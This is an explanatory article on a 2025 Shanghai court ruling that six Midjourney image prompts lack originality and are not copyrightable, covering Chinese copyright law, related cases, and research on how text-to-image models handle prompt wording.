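# The Shanghai court ruling on copyright in AI prompts

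## The dispute, the ruling and the law behind it

On 6 November 2025 the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai ruled that six text prompts for Midjourney, an AI system that makes pictures from users' written instructions, were not literary works and that copyright did not protect them. The company that wrote the prompts had sued over near-identical pictures that it alleged other people had made with the same words. The ruling covers only those six prompts, and the court accepted that a prompt with enough original wording could qualify as a work.

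The plaintiff claimed rights in the prompts, whereas earlier Chinese litigation over AI pictures had mostly concerned the pictures themselves. MLex's *Chinese court rejects copyright claims over AI prompts in landmark case* (2025) described the decision as the first in Shanghai on copyright in prompts. The Shanghai High People's Court, the city's highest court, went further and said that no earlier judgment had addressed whether prompts are works at all, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. A year after the judgment, the Korean lawyer Jung (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가* still called it the first ruling to answer that question directly.

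### The dispute

City News Service dates the company's first use of the prompts to August 2022. The company worked in English under the Midjourney account name BYShanC, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). Its six prompts asked for a jellyfish, two butterflies, a gem tree, a mushroom and a carp in the style of the Czech Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, as if hand-drawn on papyrus for an old encyclopedia of nature. The company then posted the pictures online.

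Not long afterwards the company came across pictures that looked almost the same, both in print and on an account belonging to the defendants on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Hu Guyue, a judge of the Huangpu court, told the Chinese news site Huanqiu that an art book had reproduced the pictures and credited them to two people surnamed Zhu and Sheng. The company then searched Midjourney, which had made the prompts public along with the images, according to the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman. It found a second account, UNI2T, whose user had entered the same six prompts and obtained similar results.

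The company asked the court to order the defendants to stop and to pay 9,000 yuan (about US$1,300), which works out at 1,500 yuan a prompt. It based its claim on the words of the prompts, which it presented as literary works, comparable to a screenplay or a stage design plan that guides other people in making the finished production. It alleged infringement of four rights that Chinese law gives to the owner of a work:

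- reproduction, the right to make copies;
- distribution, the right to supply copies to the public;
- dissemination over information networks, the right to put the work online for people to call up when they choose;
- attribution, the author's right to have their name on the work.

All four depend on the prompts being works. If the prompts were not works, the defendants could have copied every word without infringing, so most of the argument in court was about whether they were.

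The defendants argued that the prompts were unoriginal strings of public-domain terms and that they conveyed ideas, which copyright does not protect. They also argued that the company could not prove that it owned the BYShanC account or held any copyright in the prompts, and that nobody could prove that the defendants controlled UNI2T. Even if the prompts were works, they said, Midjourney's terms of service put users' prompts into an open pool for others to remix, and any use had been fair use for personal study.

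The sources disagree about who sued whom. Sookman, who published long extracts from the judgment in an unofficial machine translation, gives the case title as Chengdu Cultural Communication Co., Ltd v Information Technology (Shanghai) Co., Ltd, which means that a company from Chengdu, in Sichuan province, sued a Shanghai technology company. Huanqiu reports that a Shanghai culture company sued Zhu and Sheng, and City News Service also names these two individuals as the defendants. The plaintiff was probably from Chengdu, because a case title usually follows the court's file more closely than a news summary does, and machine translation is unlikely to have introduced the name of a city. Both accounts of the defendants may be partly right, since a short case title can leave out some of the parties. The full Chinese judgment would settle both questions. The answers matter little for the law,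 because the court's view of the prompts would have been the same whoever had copied them.

### The judgment and how news of it spread

The court dismissed every claim, on three grounds:

1. The prompts lacked originality.
2. The prompts were ideas and not expression.
3. Even if copyright had protected the prompts, the company had not proved that the defendants controlled the UNI2T account.

Any one of these grounds was enough to defeat the claim, so a plaintiff would have needed both firm evidence about the account and more literary prompts. China IP Law Update does not list Midjourney's terms of service or fair use among the grounds, so a defendant in another case could raise both again.

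TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, briefly reported the ruling in English on 7 November 2025, the day after the judgment, and MLex followed on 17 November. The case reached a much wider English-speaking readership in March 2026, when Aaron Wininger, who directs the China intellectual property practice of an American law firm, summarised it for China IP Law Update. National Law Review reprinted his text on 9 March as *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). Wininger noted then that no court had selected the decision as a guiding or typical case. The Shanghai High People's Court has since published it as a typical case, a non-binding example for other courts.

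The ruling leaves open the possibility that some prompts are protected by copyright. In the extracts that Sookman reproduces, the court wrote that the more specific and detailed a prompt is, the more likely it is to meet the requirement of originality, and it gave an example of a prompt that might count as a work. Huanqiu, whose report includes the judge's own comments, similarly wrote that prompts have no automatic protection, but that one may be a work if it shows personal choices and forms a complete, coherent piece of expression. Jung reads the decision the same way. Some readers took the ruling to reach much further than it does. TechNode opened its report by stating, without qualification, that the court had decided AI prompts are not copyrightable works. DDG's *Prompts, AI and Copyright* (2026), a French law firm's commentary from January, concluded that prompts are not protectable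 "however sophisticated they may be".

### What Chinese law counts as a work

Article 3 of China's Copyright Law defines a work as an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that a person can express in a certain form. It lists categories including written works (here, literary works), music, fine art, photographs and software. Copyright does not require registration, but a court hearing an infringement claim must first find that the disputed material meets this definition.

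On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI, and officials from its research office published a commentary on it. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (An, 2026) reports that the commentary derives three requirements from Article 3: a human being must have created the work, the work must be original, and it must have some form of expression. The opinion left open whether AI output, meaning the picture or text that the system produces, can meet these requirements, because the drafters could not agree. A prompt that a person has typed, however, clearly meets the first and third, since a human wrote it and it consists of words. For the six Midjourney prompts, the difficulty was originality, and whether the words contained any expression beyond the idea of a picture.

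A case in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) shows how another court applied the definition. The plaintiff, surnamed Li, had used Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, to make a photograph-like close-up of a young woman at dusk. Someone surnamed Liu cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture in an online article. The Beijing court considered the elements of Article 3 one at a time. It found that the picture belonged to the field of art and had a form, because it looked no different from ordinary photographs and paintings. It was an intellectual achievement because Li had put thought into it from first conception to final choice. It was original because it differed recognisably from earlier works and because Li's selections and corrections reflected personal taste and judgment. The court concluded that the picture was a work of fine art. Both courts applied the same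 article, but the outcomes don't conflict, because the Beijing dispute was over an image and not a prompt.

**Originality** is the main issue in both cases. The Chinese term, *duchuangxing*, joins a character for "alone" with one for "create", and the legal requirement has the same two parts. The author must have made the work independently, without copying, and must have made creative choices that show in the result. Someone who lists a building's tenants in order of floor has copied nobody, but the list is not original because it leaves no room for choice. Hard work does not make up for a lack of creative choice, and the Huangpu court said as much about users who spend long hours revising their prompts. Originality does not require novelty or artistic merit, so two painters who separately produce similar views of the same bridge may each have made an original work. Other countries set different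 thresholds, so a text that fails in Shanghai could in principle pass elsewhere.

The other basic rule separates **idea from expression**: copyright protects the particular form an author gives to an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. Lei (2023), in *著作权侵权面面观*, a lecture for students at Sichuan University, illustrates the rule with two of the most famous poets in Chinese, Li Bai and Du Fu, who both wrote about homesickness on a moonlit night. Li Bai's speaker looks up at the bright moon, then lowers his head and thinks of home. Du Fu writes that the dew turns white from tonight and that the moon is brighter over his native place. If the two poets were alive today, they would own the copyright in their lines, but another poet could still write about moonlight and homesickness without asking either of them.

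Lei warns academics that copyright does not stop them from restating another scholar's theory in their own words, but a university may still punish them under a Ministry of Education regulation on academic misconduct if they fail to cite it.

The line between idea and expression is fairly easy to draw in a poem, because readers value the wording for its own sake. It is harder to draw in a prompt, because the words are there to obtain something else. The same prompt can look like a text that somebody composed or like an order for a picture that somebody has in mind. The company took the first view of its six prompts and the defendants took the second.

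### Where the Huangpu court stands, and whether its judgment is final

The Huangpu District People's Court is a basic people's court, the lowest of China's four ranks of ordinary court. Basic courts sit in districts and counties and try most cases. Above them are the intermediate people's courts, then one high people's court for each province or province-level city such as Shanghai, and then the Supreme People's Court in Beijing. A losing party can normally appeal once, to the next rank up, and the appeal judgment is final unless the case is retried, which is rare.

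In Shanghai, appeals in ordinary copyright cases go to the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court, a specialist court of intermediate rank. In 2023 it took in 678 copyright cases on appeal and 411 at first instance, all 411 of them about software (Shanghai Intellectual Property Court, 2024, *2023年上海知识产权法院著作权典型案例及评析*). A claim over prompts as literary works therefore starts in a district court and reaches the specialist court only if someone appeals.

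In the case number, (2025) Hu 0101 Min Chu No. 14775, *Hu* is the traditional short name for Shanghai, 0101 identifies the Huangpu court, and *min chu* means a civil case at first instance. An appeal judgment would have a new number containing *min zhong*, which means a civil case at final instance.

Huanqiu calls the decision a first-instance judgment but doesn't say whether it was appealed or has taken effect. The omission may be significant, because the same article reports that in a second AI dispute, from Hangzhou, neither side appealed and the judgment has taken effect. City News Service, writing after the High People's Court had picked the prompts case as an example, mentions only the district court's dismissal.

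The judgment is probably final, though no public statement confirms it. A party in China ordinarily has fifteen days from receiving a judgment to appeal, so the period here had very probably run out by the end of 2025. Appeals can also move fast. In a copyright case about an AI platform whose users had trained models on a cartoon character, CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* dates the appeal's filing to 28 October 2024 and the judgment of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court to 30 December, nine weeks later. An appeal over the prompts at that pace would have ended in early 2026, before the Shanghai High People's Court published the case. Courts also tend to choose finished cases as examples. A lawyer who means to rely on the judgment should still check for an appeal number first.

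Even a final judgment from a basic court binds only the parties. Chinese courts do not follow precedent in the way that English or American courts do, and a district court's reasoning does not formally bind other district courts. In March 2025 the Changshu People's Court, also a basic court, in neighbouring Jiangsu province, announced that it had decided a dispute over a Midjourney picture of half a heart floating on water, as *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes. If a plaintiff brought a case over a prompt to Changshu, the judges could consider the Huangpu decision but would be free to reach their own conclusion from the wording before them.

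## Establishing what a prompt says and does

A court hearing a claim over prompts has to begin with their exact text. Sookman reproduces all six of the company's prompts from the judgment, and they follow one pattern. Each opens with "Art Nouveau style illustration of", names a living thing and a gemstone, adds "by Alphonse Maria Mucha", and continues with a list of short phrases. The prompts range from 25 to 38 words, and none contains a main verb.

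| Prompt | Main element | Some of the other phrases | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Aquamarines Stygiomedusa gigantea" (a deep-sea jellyfish) | "Gorgeous gold inlaid wooden picture frame", "Mirror symmetry" | 29 |
| 2 | "Turquoise Butterfly" | "Biological notes", "Central composition" | 26 |
| 3 | "lapis lazuli Butterfly" | "Biological notes", "Mirror symmetry" | 25 |
| 4 | "Amethyst gem tree" | "Notes for organisms", "interpretative statement" | 28 |
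| 5 | "the emerald ganoderma scene" | "Encyclopedia of Plants", "Rich and detail texture" | 37 |
| 6 | "Brocade carp in Black Opal" | "Encyclopedia of Marine life", "Fine black koi texture details" | 38 |

Ten words, including "Papyrus", appear in all six prompts. The two butterfly prompts are the most alike, differing only in the gemstone and in the phrase "Central composition", which appears in the turquoise one.

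The wording varies slightly within Sookman's machine-translated extracts. Prompt five has "biolysical analysis" in his full text but "biophysical analysis" in the court's discussion. The original entry in the Midjourney account would show which is right. The explanations under each prompt in his article come from ChatGPT and the illustrations from DALL-E, another text-to-image model, so neither is evidence of what the company's pictures looked like.

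### Prompt five, part by part

The court sorted the contents of the prompts under five headings, which closely follow a breakdown of prompt five that the company itself had offered. The subject of prompt five is a ganoderma, a woody bracket fungus (*lingzhi* in Chinese). Its phrases fall under the headings like this:

- artistic style: "Art Nouveau style" and "by Alphonse Maria Mucha";
- main element: "the emerald ganoderma scene";
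- material and detail: "Papyrus", "Hand drawn manuscript", "Intricate", "elaborate" and "Rich and detail texture";
- scientific context: "biolysical analysis", "A detailed explanation of plants" and "Encyclopedia of Plants", which together suggest a page from a natural history book;
- composition: "Center of the composition", which places the mushroom in the middle.

The prompt doesn't specify how many mushrooms there are, what surrounds them, where the notes go on the page or what colours to use besides emerald. It includes a request for a detailed explanation of plants but none of the explanation itself. The court noted that Midjourney fills in details in its default style when a prompt is short or vague.

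Sookman suggests that the court may not have appreciated how much information each word gave Midjourney. He has a point about names. Mucha's three-word name can bring into a picture flowing outlines and ornamental borders that would take a paragraph to describe. But the model learned those features from other pictures, and the company did not describe them in its prompt. A reader can easily confuse what a prompt says with what a model associates with its words. ChatGPT's explanation of prompt five, for example, mentions a possible glow and floral motifs that are not in the prompt.

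### How a model turns the words into a picture

The court described Midjourney as using diffusion, a method in which a model learns from captioned pictures how to make a new picture by removing random noise. Midjourney's exact design is not public. When Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, listed the components of 13 models, they had to leave Midjourney's blank. Diffusion models do share the same broad steps, however:

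1. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, give the example of "cube", which becomes "cu" and "be". One widely used tokenizer split about 32% of the words in a large set of picture captions. A rare word such as "ganoderma" probably becomes several tokens.
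2. A text encoder converts the tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The numbers for a word usually also depend on its neighbours and its position. Witteveen and Andrews (2022), in *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*, report that the leading models of that year took their vectors from encoders such as CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches pictures with text.
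3. The seed fixes a field of random noise, which looks like the static on an old television.
4. The model estimates what part of the static is noise, using the vectors as a guide, and removes a little of it. It repeats this many times until a picture remains. The overall layout forms in the early steps, according to *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), and finer detail comes later.

*Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process as a function, G({w}; s, θ), where w is the words of the prompt, s is the seed and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The company wrote only w, and everything the model learned about Mucha or papyrus is in θ.

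The court divided what a Midjourney user can enter into image prompts, text prompts and suffix parameters. An image prompt is a picture supplied as a reference, and suffix parameters are settings typed after the text, such as the picture's proportions or seed. The court listed three combinations: text alone, text with parameters, and all three together. It considered that the text usually has the most control over the result. The six prompts, as Sookman reproduces them, consist of text alone. If the company also chose a seed or other settings, these were not part of the text it claimed.

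### Whether a list is the natural form for a prompt

The company explained its use of lists by arguing that a language model breaks text into tokens and converts them into vectors, so it processes words more easily than sentences, while people find sentences easier. It concluded that the best prompt is a series of words and phrases, and that its author's originality lies in choosing and arranging them.

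The account of tokens and vectors is broadly correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A tokenizer splits a sentence the same way it splits a list, and the encoder converts both into vectors. The court seems to have accepted part of the argument, since it wrote that the nature of the model limited these prompts to words or phrases. But in the same passage it said that a Midjourney text prompt can be a complete sentence, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

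Custom is a better explanation for the lists. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) describes an online community whose members shared templates and added "modifiers", words that steer the picture. Tang and colleagues studied 1,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts by real users, and found that most had a noun phrase followed by keywords, as in "cat beside road, 4k". The average length was about 25 words. The company's prompts have the same form and are about as long or somewhat longer.

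### Connecting words and word order

Such a custom could still have had a technical basis if connecting words made no difference to the pictures. Liu and Chilton tested this in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2022). They combined 12 subjects, such as "love" and "river", with 12 styles, such as Cubism, and phrased each combination in nine ways. One version might be "a painting of love in the abstract style" and another "love abstract art". Two people with art backgrounds viewed the 1,296 pictures in grids of nine and marked any that were clearly better or worse than the rest. The phrasing made no significant difference (p = 0.55), and Liu and Chilton advised users to focus on subject and style keywords instead of connecting words.

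Their result weakly supports the company's practice. The two raters gave the same verdict on 71.3% of the pictures, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.0013, where 0 means no better than chance. With ratings that noisy, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The raters also did not judge whether a picture matched its prompt. The experiment used VQGAN+CLIP rather than a diffusion model. VQGAN+CLIP repeatedly adjusts a picture until CLIP scores it as a good match for the text.

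Word order has a clearer effect. When a prompt names two animals, diffusion models often leave one out. An experiment in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) used 400 such prompts, then swapped the animals' names. In the original order, pictures with only the first animal outnumbered pictures with only the second by 2.30 to 1. After the swap, the ratio for the same animals fell to 0.46 to 1, so the animal now named first had the advantage.

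The order of phrases in a list can also change the picture. In an example from *Semantic-Aware Caching for Efficient Image Generation in Edge Computing* (2025), the car dominated the picture when "a car, parked" came first, and the surroundings did when "the street, the rain" came first. That example rests on a handful of pictures, and the effect can be small. When *Consistent text-to-image generation via scene de-contextualization* (2025) reversed the character and scene halves of prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, a score for how much the character varied between pictures rose only from 0.278 to 0.289.

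The defendants had argued that the order of the words in the six prompts had no specific meaning. That was probably wrong about how the model behaves. Moving "Papyrus" to the front of prompt five might well make the page take up more of the picture and the mushroom less. But a model can respond to word order without following grammar. To measure the difference, Zhu and colleagues wrote sets of three sentences from nearly the same words. In each set, one reordering changed the meaning, as when "a cat chasing a mouse" becomes "a mouse chasing a cat", and the other kept it. Each of 13 models generated pictures for all the sentences, and four AI systems graded how well the pictures matched them.

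The final score was the change in the match when the meaning changed, minus the change when it stayed the same. A perfect model would score 1. Midjourney V6, a later version than the company used in 2022, scored between 0.03 and 0.07 depending on the grader, and the best models reached about 0.2. With GPT-4o as grader, Midjourney's match changed by 0.40 when the new order changed the meaning and by 0.33 when it didn't.

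These experiments mostly tested models from 2022 to 2024. Newer systems handle full sentences much better, and some, such as FLUX.2 from 2025, use a large language model as the text encoder. Spingarn and colleagues examined how Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 use a sentence by replacing each word's vectors with averages from unrelated sentences that had the word in the same position. This removed any information about the word's neighbours, but the models could still tell "a white box on a black box" from the reverse. In most tests, an AI judge rated the pictures no worse than ordinary ones at least 65% of the time. On long, detailed prompts, the figure was between 41.5% and 57%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, it was 0.2%.

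The newer image models can evidently work out much of a sentence's structure from the words and their positions. Keywords alone still often work. With positions also removed and only the meanings of separate tokens left, the pictures were no worse in more than 40% of cases in most tests. So the company's lists were a workable way to write prompts in 2022 and still would be now. But someone writing a prompt in 2026 could turn prompt five into a paragraph of ordinary prose and usually get a suitable picture, so they would find it harder to tell a court that the technology required a list.

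### Why one prompt gives many pictures

A new seed gives the model different noise to start from, so the same words produce a different picture. In a second experiment, Liu and Chilton kept the phrasing fixed and tried nine seeds with each combination of subject and style. This time the differences in quality were significant (p < 0.01), although the raters again agreed only slightly. Liu and Chilton recommended trying between three and nine seeds before giving up on a prompt.

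Tang and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures that Stable Diffusion XL, Imagen or DALL-E 3 had made from the same prompt with different seeds. People saw high similarity in roughly 20% of the pairs, medium in 40%, low in 30% and none in 10%. The researchers also made 300 pictures from each of 50 prompts. Near-duplicates appeared after 10 to 50 seeds with Imagen and after 50 to 200 with the other two models.

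Longer prompts and more concrete words tended to produce more similar pictures, with modest correlations of 0.30 for the number of words and 0.25 for concreteness. Prompt five is longer than average and specifies an artist, a material and a central subject, so its pictures would probably resemble one another more than those from most prompts.

The output of some recent models varies even less. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports surprisingly little variation across repeated runs of one prompt in SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that current models often produce homogeneous pictures.

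Keeping the seed doesn't guarantee the same picture either. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) compares six models on three types of graphics processor. Even with the prompt and seed fixed, the picture could change with the type of processor, or with whether the system made it alone or in a batch. Usually the new picture was different but equally good. Failing to recreate a picture is therefore weak evidence that somebody is lying about how they made it. This matters for the Midjourney user in *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), who could not regenerate her butterfly-shaped chairs.

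Similar pictures are ambiguous evidence that someone copied a prompt. The same prompt may produce visibly different pictures, so differences don't rule out copying. Two people who each ask in their own words for an emerald mushroom in Mucha's style may get pictures that look alike, and software that guesses a prompt from a picture cannot reliably tell which words produced it. A person can also copy a picture without seeing the prompt. The identical text that the company found under the UNI2T account was much better evidence that somebody had reused its prompts than the pictures on Xiaohongshu were.

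## Deciding whether the wording is original

Even a word-for-word copy of the six prompts would infringe copyright only if the company had made creative choices that show in the wording. The company said it had made four, which Sookman's extracts from the judgment set out:

- It took Art Nouveau, which it described as common in building materials, and Mucha, who mostly drew beautiful young women and advertisements, and applied both to plants and animals.
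- It paired each living thing with a gemstone, as in "Amethyst gem tree".
- It picked papyrus from the usual Western art materials and combined it with imaginary plants and Mucha's lines, for a mixed style that was ancient, fantastical and yet realistic.
- It adapted natural history illustration into old-fashioned notes on species that do not exist.

The company admitted that many of its terms were in the public domain, but argued that it had selected and arranged them in an original way. It also argued that even a very short text could reflect an author's choices.

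Most of these are choices about a picture. Papyrus may be an unusual material for a Mucha, but the prompts convey that choice with one ordinary word, "Papyrus". The company had to show that its wording was original, but it argued mainly for the originality of the picture it had in mind. The combination was also less unusual than the company suggested. Art Nouveau designers took much of their ornament from plants, and in 1900 Mucha published *The Precious Stones*, four decorative panels that depict gems, including amethyst and emerald, as women above flowers in matching colours.

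### Whether choosing words for a machine is creative

The defendants argued that the prompts were unoriginal strings of common terms and, more broadly, that writing a prompt is never a creative act. They said that an AI system splits creation into two stages, and that the prompt belongs to the process, not the result. They also said that a prompt does not serve communication between people because it is addressed to a machine, and that choosing its words takes an ability to appreciate rather than to create. They compared writing a prompt to typing search terms into Baidu, a Chinese search engine.

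The argument about two stages would also exclude screenplays, which are one stage in making a film but can still be literary works. The company's comparison with screenplays was therefore useful. The argument about communication is equally weak, because Article 2 of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Copyright Law of China* (2020) gives copyright to works "whether published or not". A diary that its author keeps in a locked drawer can therefore qualify.

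Nor does Chinese law treat selection as mere taste. Article 15 of the same law recognises works whose only originality is in how somebody selected or arranged the contents. A court in Wuhan has since counted writing storyboard prompts and screening AI-generated clips as creative work on a video series, according to He Zhengxin and Zheng Yaman (2026), in *改名“搬运”AI微短剧是否构成侵权？*

The comparison with Baidu works better for very short prompts, since a person could type "turquoise butterfly" into either system. The company answered that its prompts were creative prompts, not search prompts, because it asked for something that did not yet exist. That is true, but it shows only that the company had an idea for a picture.

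The Huangpu court ruled for the defendants because it found the wording of these prompts too ordinary to be original. It did not adopt their broader argument, and it accepted that a user can show originality in designing and adjusting a prompt.

### The court's test

The court began with the usual rule for traditional creative work, which is that the author's choices, arrangement and design must show enough individuality. For a prompt, it looked for "substantial intellectual creativity" and personal expression.

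A prompt is original only if the user's input is "creative, not merely laborious". Spending days rearranging generic prompts or combining common style words will usually not be enough. A prompt can qualify if the user conceived it with a purpose, carefully designed its meaning, and gave it a distinctive aesthetic direction. More detailed prompts are more likely to be original, but length and complexity are not decisive.

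The guidance on detail and length is consistent if detail matters only as evidence that the writer made choices. A writer who adds detail usually has more decisions to make, but one line of verse may contain something personal when two hundred words of lens settings and lighting terms do not. The court was less careful when it linked specificity to how clearly a prompt defines the picture, since "A red cube, four centimetres wide, on a white table" defines a picture quite well in wording that nobody would call original.

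Wu makes a stronger case for effort in *Copyrightability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts*. Wu argues that because results vary from run to run, a prompt writer has to test and refine a prompt repeatedly. In a field such as medicine, the writer also needs expert knowledge, whereas non-experts tend to work haphazardly. Wu concludes that this work is intellectual creation and more than hard labour.

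Wu is right that the work takes skill, but skill in testing need not make the text personal. An expert who tries forty versions and keeps the one that produces the best picture is choosing the words by their results, and that version may be no more individual than the first. The court's position is better on this point because the company claimed copyright in the text.

The process of writing can still be relevant. Wan and Li (2025), in *论著作权法中作品独创性的判断方法*, reject the view that originality has nothing to do with how an author worked. They treat a difference between two texts as only a convenient sign of originality, and propose a method in three steps:

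1. Group the text with others that people make in the same way, using narrower groups than the categories in the statute.
2. Decide whether the usual way of making such texts leaves room for choice.
3. Decide whether what this author did and intended is enough to tie this text to this person.

The relevant group would be keyword prompts for pictures. Their writers have a lot of freedom in choosing a subject but much less in phrasing it, since many of them reuse shared templates and modifiers. To satisfy the third step, a plaintiff would want drafts showing that it rejected some wordings in favour of others. Jung advises companies to keep every version of their prompts for much the same reason. But drafts that record only which picture looked better would add little to a claim to copyright in the words.

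### Grammar and narrative

The court first objected to the form of the six prompts when it applied its test to them. It said the elements were "simply listed without grammatical or logical connections", in no order and with no progression or narrative. As an example, it said that "Ancient hand-painted manuscripts" and "Complex and delicate jellyfish texture", both from the first prompt, each mean something but lack coherence together.

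This overstates the disorder. The six prompts follow one pattern, and each opens with a grammatical request for an illustration *of* something *by* Mucha. It would have been more accurate to say the order is regular but means nothing to a human reader. Swapping "Papyrus" and "Hand drawn manuscript" would not change the text's meaning, even if it changed the picture.

The law does not expressly require a literary work to have grammar or a story. The State Council's *中华人民共和国著作权法实施条例* (2013), the regulations that implement the Copyright Law, define written works as novels, poems, essays, treatises and other works in written form, and a treatise has no plot. The government published a draft revision in July 2026, but the changes highlighted in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Copyright Administration Releases Draft Amendments to Copyright Law Implementing Regulations* (2026) do not include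 a new definition of written works.

Poetry is the hardest comparison for the court. "Autumn Thoughts", by the Yuan dynasty poet Ma Zhiyuan, is one of the best-known short poems in Chinese. Its first three lines name nine commonplace things in eighteen characters, with no verbs and nothing joining them grammatically: withered vines, old trees, crows at dusk, a small bridge, flowing water, houses, an old road, the west wind and a thin horse. This looks a lot like a prompt, but if a living poet had written the poem, a Chinese court would surely treat it as a work.

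A reader of the poem supplies the missing links between its images, and each image changes how the others read. The houses by the water are somebody's home, and the thin horse on the old road belongs to a person who is far from his own. Two closing lines add the setting sun and the heartbroken traveller. In prompt one, the "Gorgeous gold inlaid wooden picture frame" doesn't change how anyone reads the jellyfish. So a lack of grammar cannot be enough to defeat a claim, but a court can sensibly look for a lack of coherence between the parts.

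On Jung's reading of the judgment, a prompt may qualify as original through narrative structure, an unusual arrangement of language or grammar, or highly creative editing. Any one of these is enough, so a poem without verbs could qualify without telling a story. This reading fits such a poem better than a strict requirement of grammar does.

### Common terms and familiar techniques

The court also found that the styles, materials and compositions in the prompts were conventional in the field and showed no distinctive aesthetic judgment. It said that painters often apply a familiar style to a new subject, and that artists commonly pair gemstones with animals and plants because of their colour, shape or symbolism.

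This is plainly right for most of the phrases. "Mirror symmetry" and "Intricate" are ordinary terms that anyone can use. The gemstone pairings vary more in originality. "Turquoise Butterfly" could simply mean a blue-green butterfly, and gift shops sell amethyst gem trees. Few people would think of *Stygiomedusa gigantea*, a rarely seen deep-sea jellyfish, and fewer would pair it with aquamarine, although the stone's name means "sea water", which gives an association of the kind the court described.

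In the extracts, the court dealt with all the pairings together, as a technique. This approach can easily turn into a demand for novelty, which originality does not require. Rhyme is also a common technique, yet a poet can use it to write an original poem. Others pair gems with animals, but this shows only that the company needed something more than the technique. The company's difficulty was that each pairing names a creature in a few words without describing it further.

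### Completeness and beauty

The court accepted that the law sets no minimum number of words, but it required a literary work to have "completeness of expression" and a certain depth. It found that phrases such as "Hand drawn manuscript" and "Biological notes" had neither, because they only specified a style and scene for the AI to produce, without giving them any deeper interpretation or special meaning. It also found that the phrases did not show "the necessary artistic beauty".

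Judging the prompts by their fragments was a little unfair, because almost any text looks incomplete when read three words at a time. The company was also right that a short text can be original. Lei cites two couplets about moonlight, by Li Bai and Du Fu, as examples of original expression, and each has only ten characters. Both come from longer poems, so they do not prove that ten characters can stand alone as a work, but they show how much individual choice can go into ten characters.

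The requirement makes more sense when a court applies it to the old-fashioned notes on imaginary plants that the company claimed to have invented. In its prompts, the company only asked Midjourney for such notes. If it had written even two sentences about where the emerald ganoderma grows and who eats it, it would have had some literary content to rely on.

The court's reference to artistic beauty is the weakest part of its reasoning. Wang Guozhu (2023) argues in *著作权法中作品独创性的审美逻辑* that courts may ask whether something is open to aesthetic judgment at all, but that its degree of aesthetic value does not affect originality. Wang applies this threshold to works of art, whereas the company claimed that its prompts were literary works. Chinese law also protects scientific writing, and an engineer's report does not have to be beautiful. The court may have meant only that the prompts had no literary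 quality, and a machine translation could hide the difference. The court could have reached the same result without mentioning artistic beauty.

### The best defence of the court's reasoning

The judgment is easiest to defend if grammar, narrative and completeness are places where originality might have appeared, rather than separate conditions that every text must meet. Writing sentences involves choosing verbs, emphasis, rhythm and what to leave unsaid, most of which a keyword list reduces to the choice of keywords. The keywords in the six prompts were mostly standard labels, which left very little that could be personal to the company. Ma Zhiyuan's poem would still count as original on this reading, because its originality lies in the choice and order of its images rather than in its grammar.

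The court also warned that if short combinations of keywords counted as works, other people who used the same or similar words would risk infringement, and part of the language would become private property. Anyone who wants a Mucha-style drawing on papyrus needs several of the ten words that all six prompts share. Someone who wrote the same prompt independently would not have copied it, but might still have to prove that in court.

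The Zhangjiagang court in Jiangsu province had already reached a similar conclusion on 19 March 2025. China Law Insight reports that in *Feng v. Dongshan Company* the court ruled that the plaintiff's AI-generated pictures were not original enough for copyright and that the prompts were not copyrightable either. This casts doubt on the Shanghai High People's Court's statement that no earlier judgment had addressed the question, unless that court meant that nobody had previously sued over the prompts themselves.

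### Whether the selection of terms is a compilation

The company's argument that it had selected and arranged public-domain terms comes close to the legal definition of a compilation. Article 15 of China's Copyright Law covers collections of "data or other materials which do not constitute a work", as long as the selection or arrangement is original. A list can meet that definition even if no grammar connects its items. For example, a museum catalogue that lists sixty objects chosen by a curator to represent a city could well be original in its selection.

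Sookman notes that the court acknowledged copyright in original compilations but did not consider whether its demands for linguistic structure should apply to them, even though compilations often have no such structure. He also points out that the court examined each prompt by itself and never considered the separate question of whether the six together were a compilation.

To be a compilation, prompt five would have to show original judgment in the choice or order of its eleven phrases. Wang Qian (2026), in *经过大量AI干预完成的短片是否属于作品？认定标准有哪些？*, gives the example of an academic journal issue whose editor chooses 10 articles from more than 300 submissions, where another editor could easily have produced a different issue. But most of the phrases in prompt five follow from the decision to make a picture of an emerald mushroom by Mucha on papyrus. The rest include "Intricate", "elaborate" and "Rich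 and detail texture", which are common near-synonyms, and the phrases are in the customary order. In DDG's reading, the court held that choosing and combining keywords was not enough, even when done deliberately. If so, the court rejected the compilation argument in substance without naming it.

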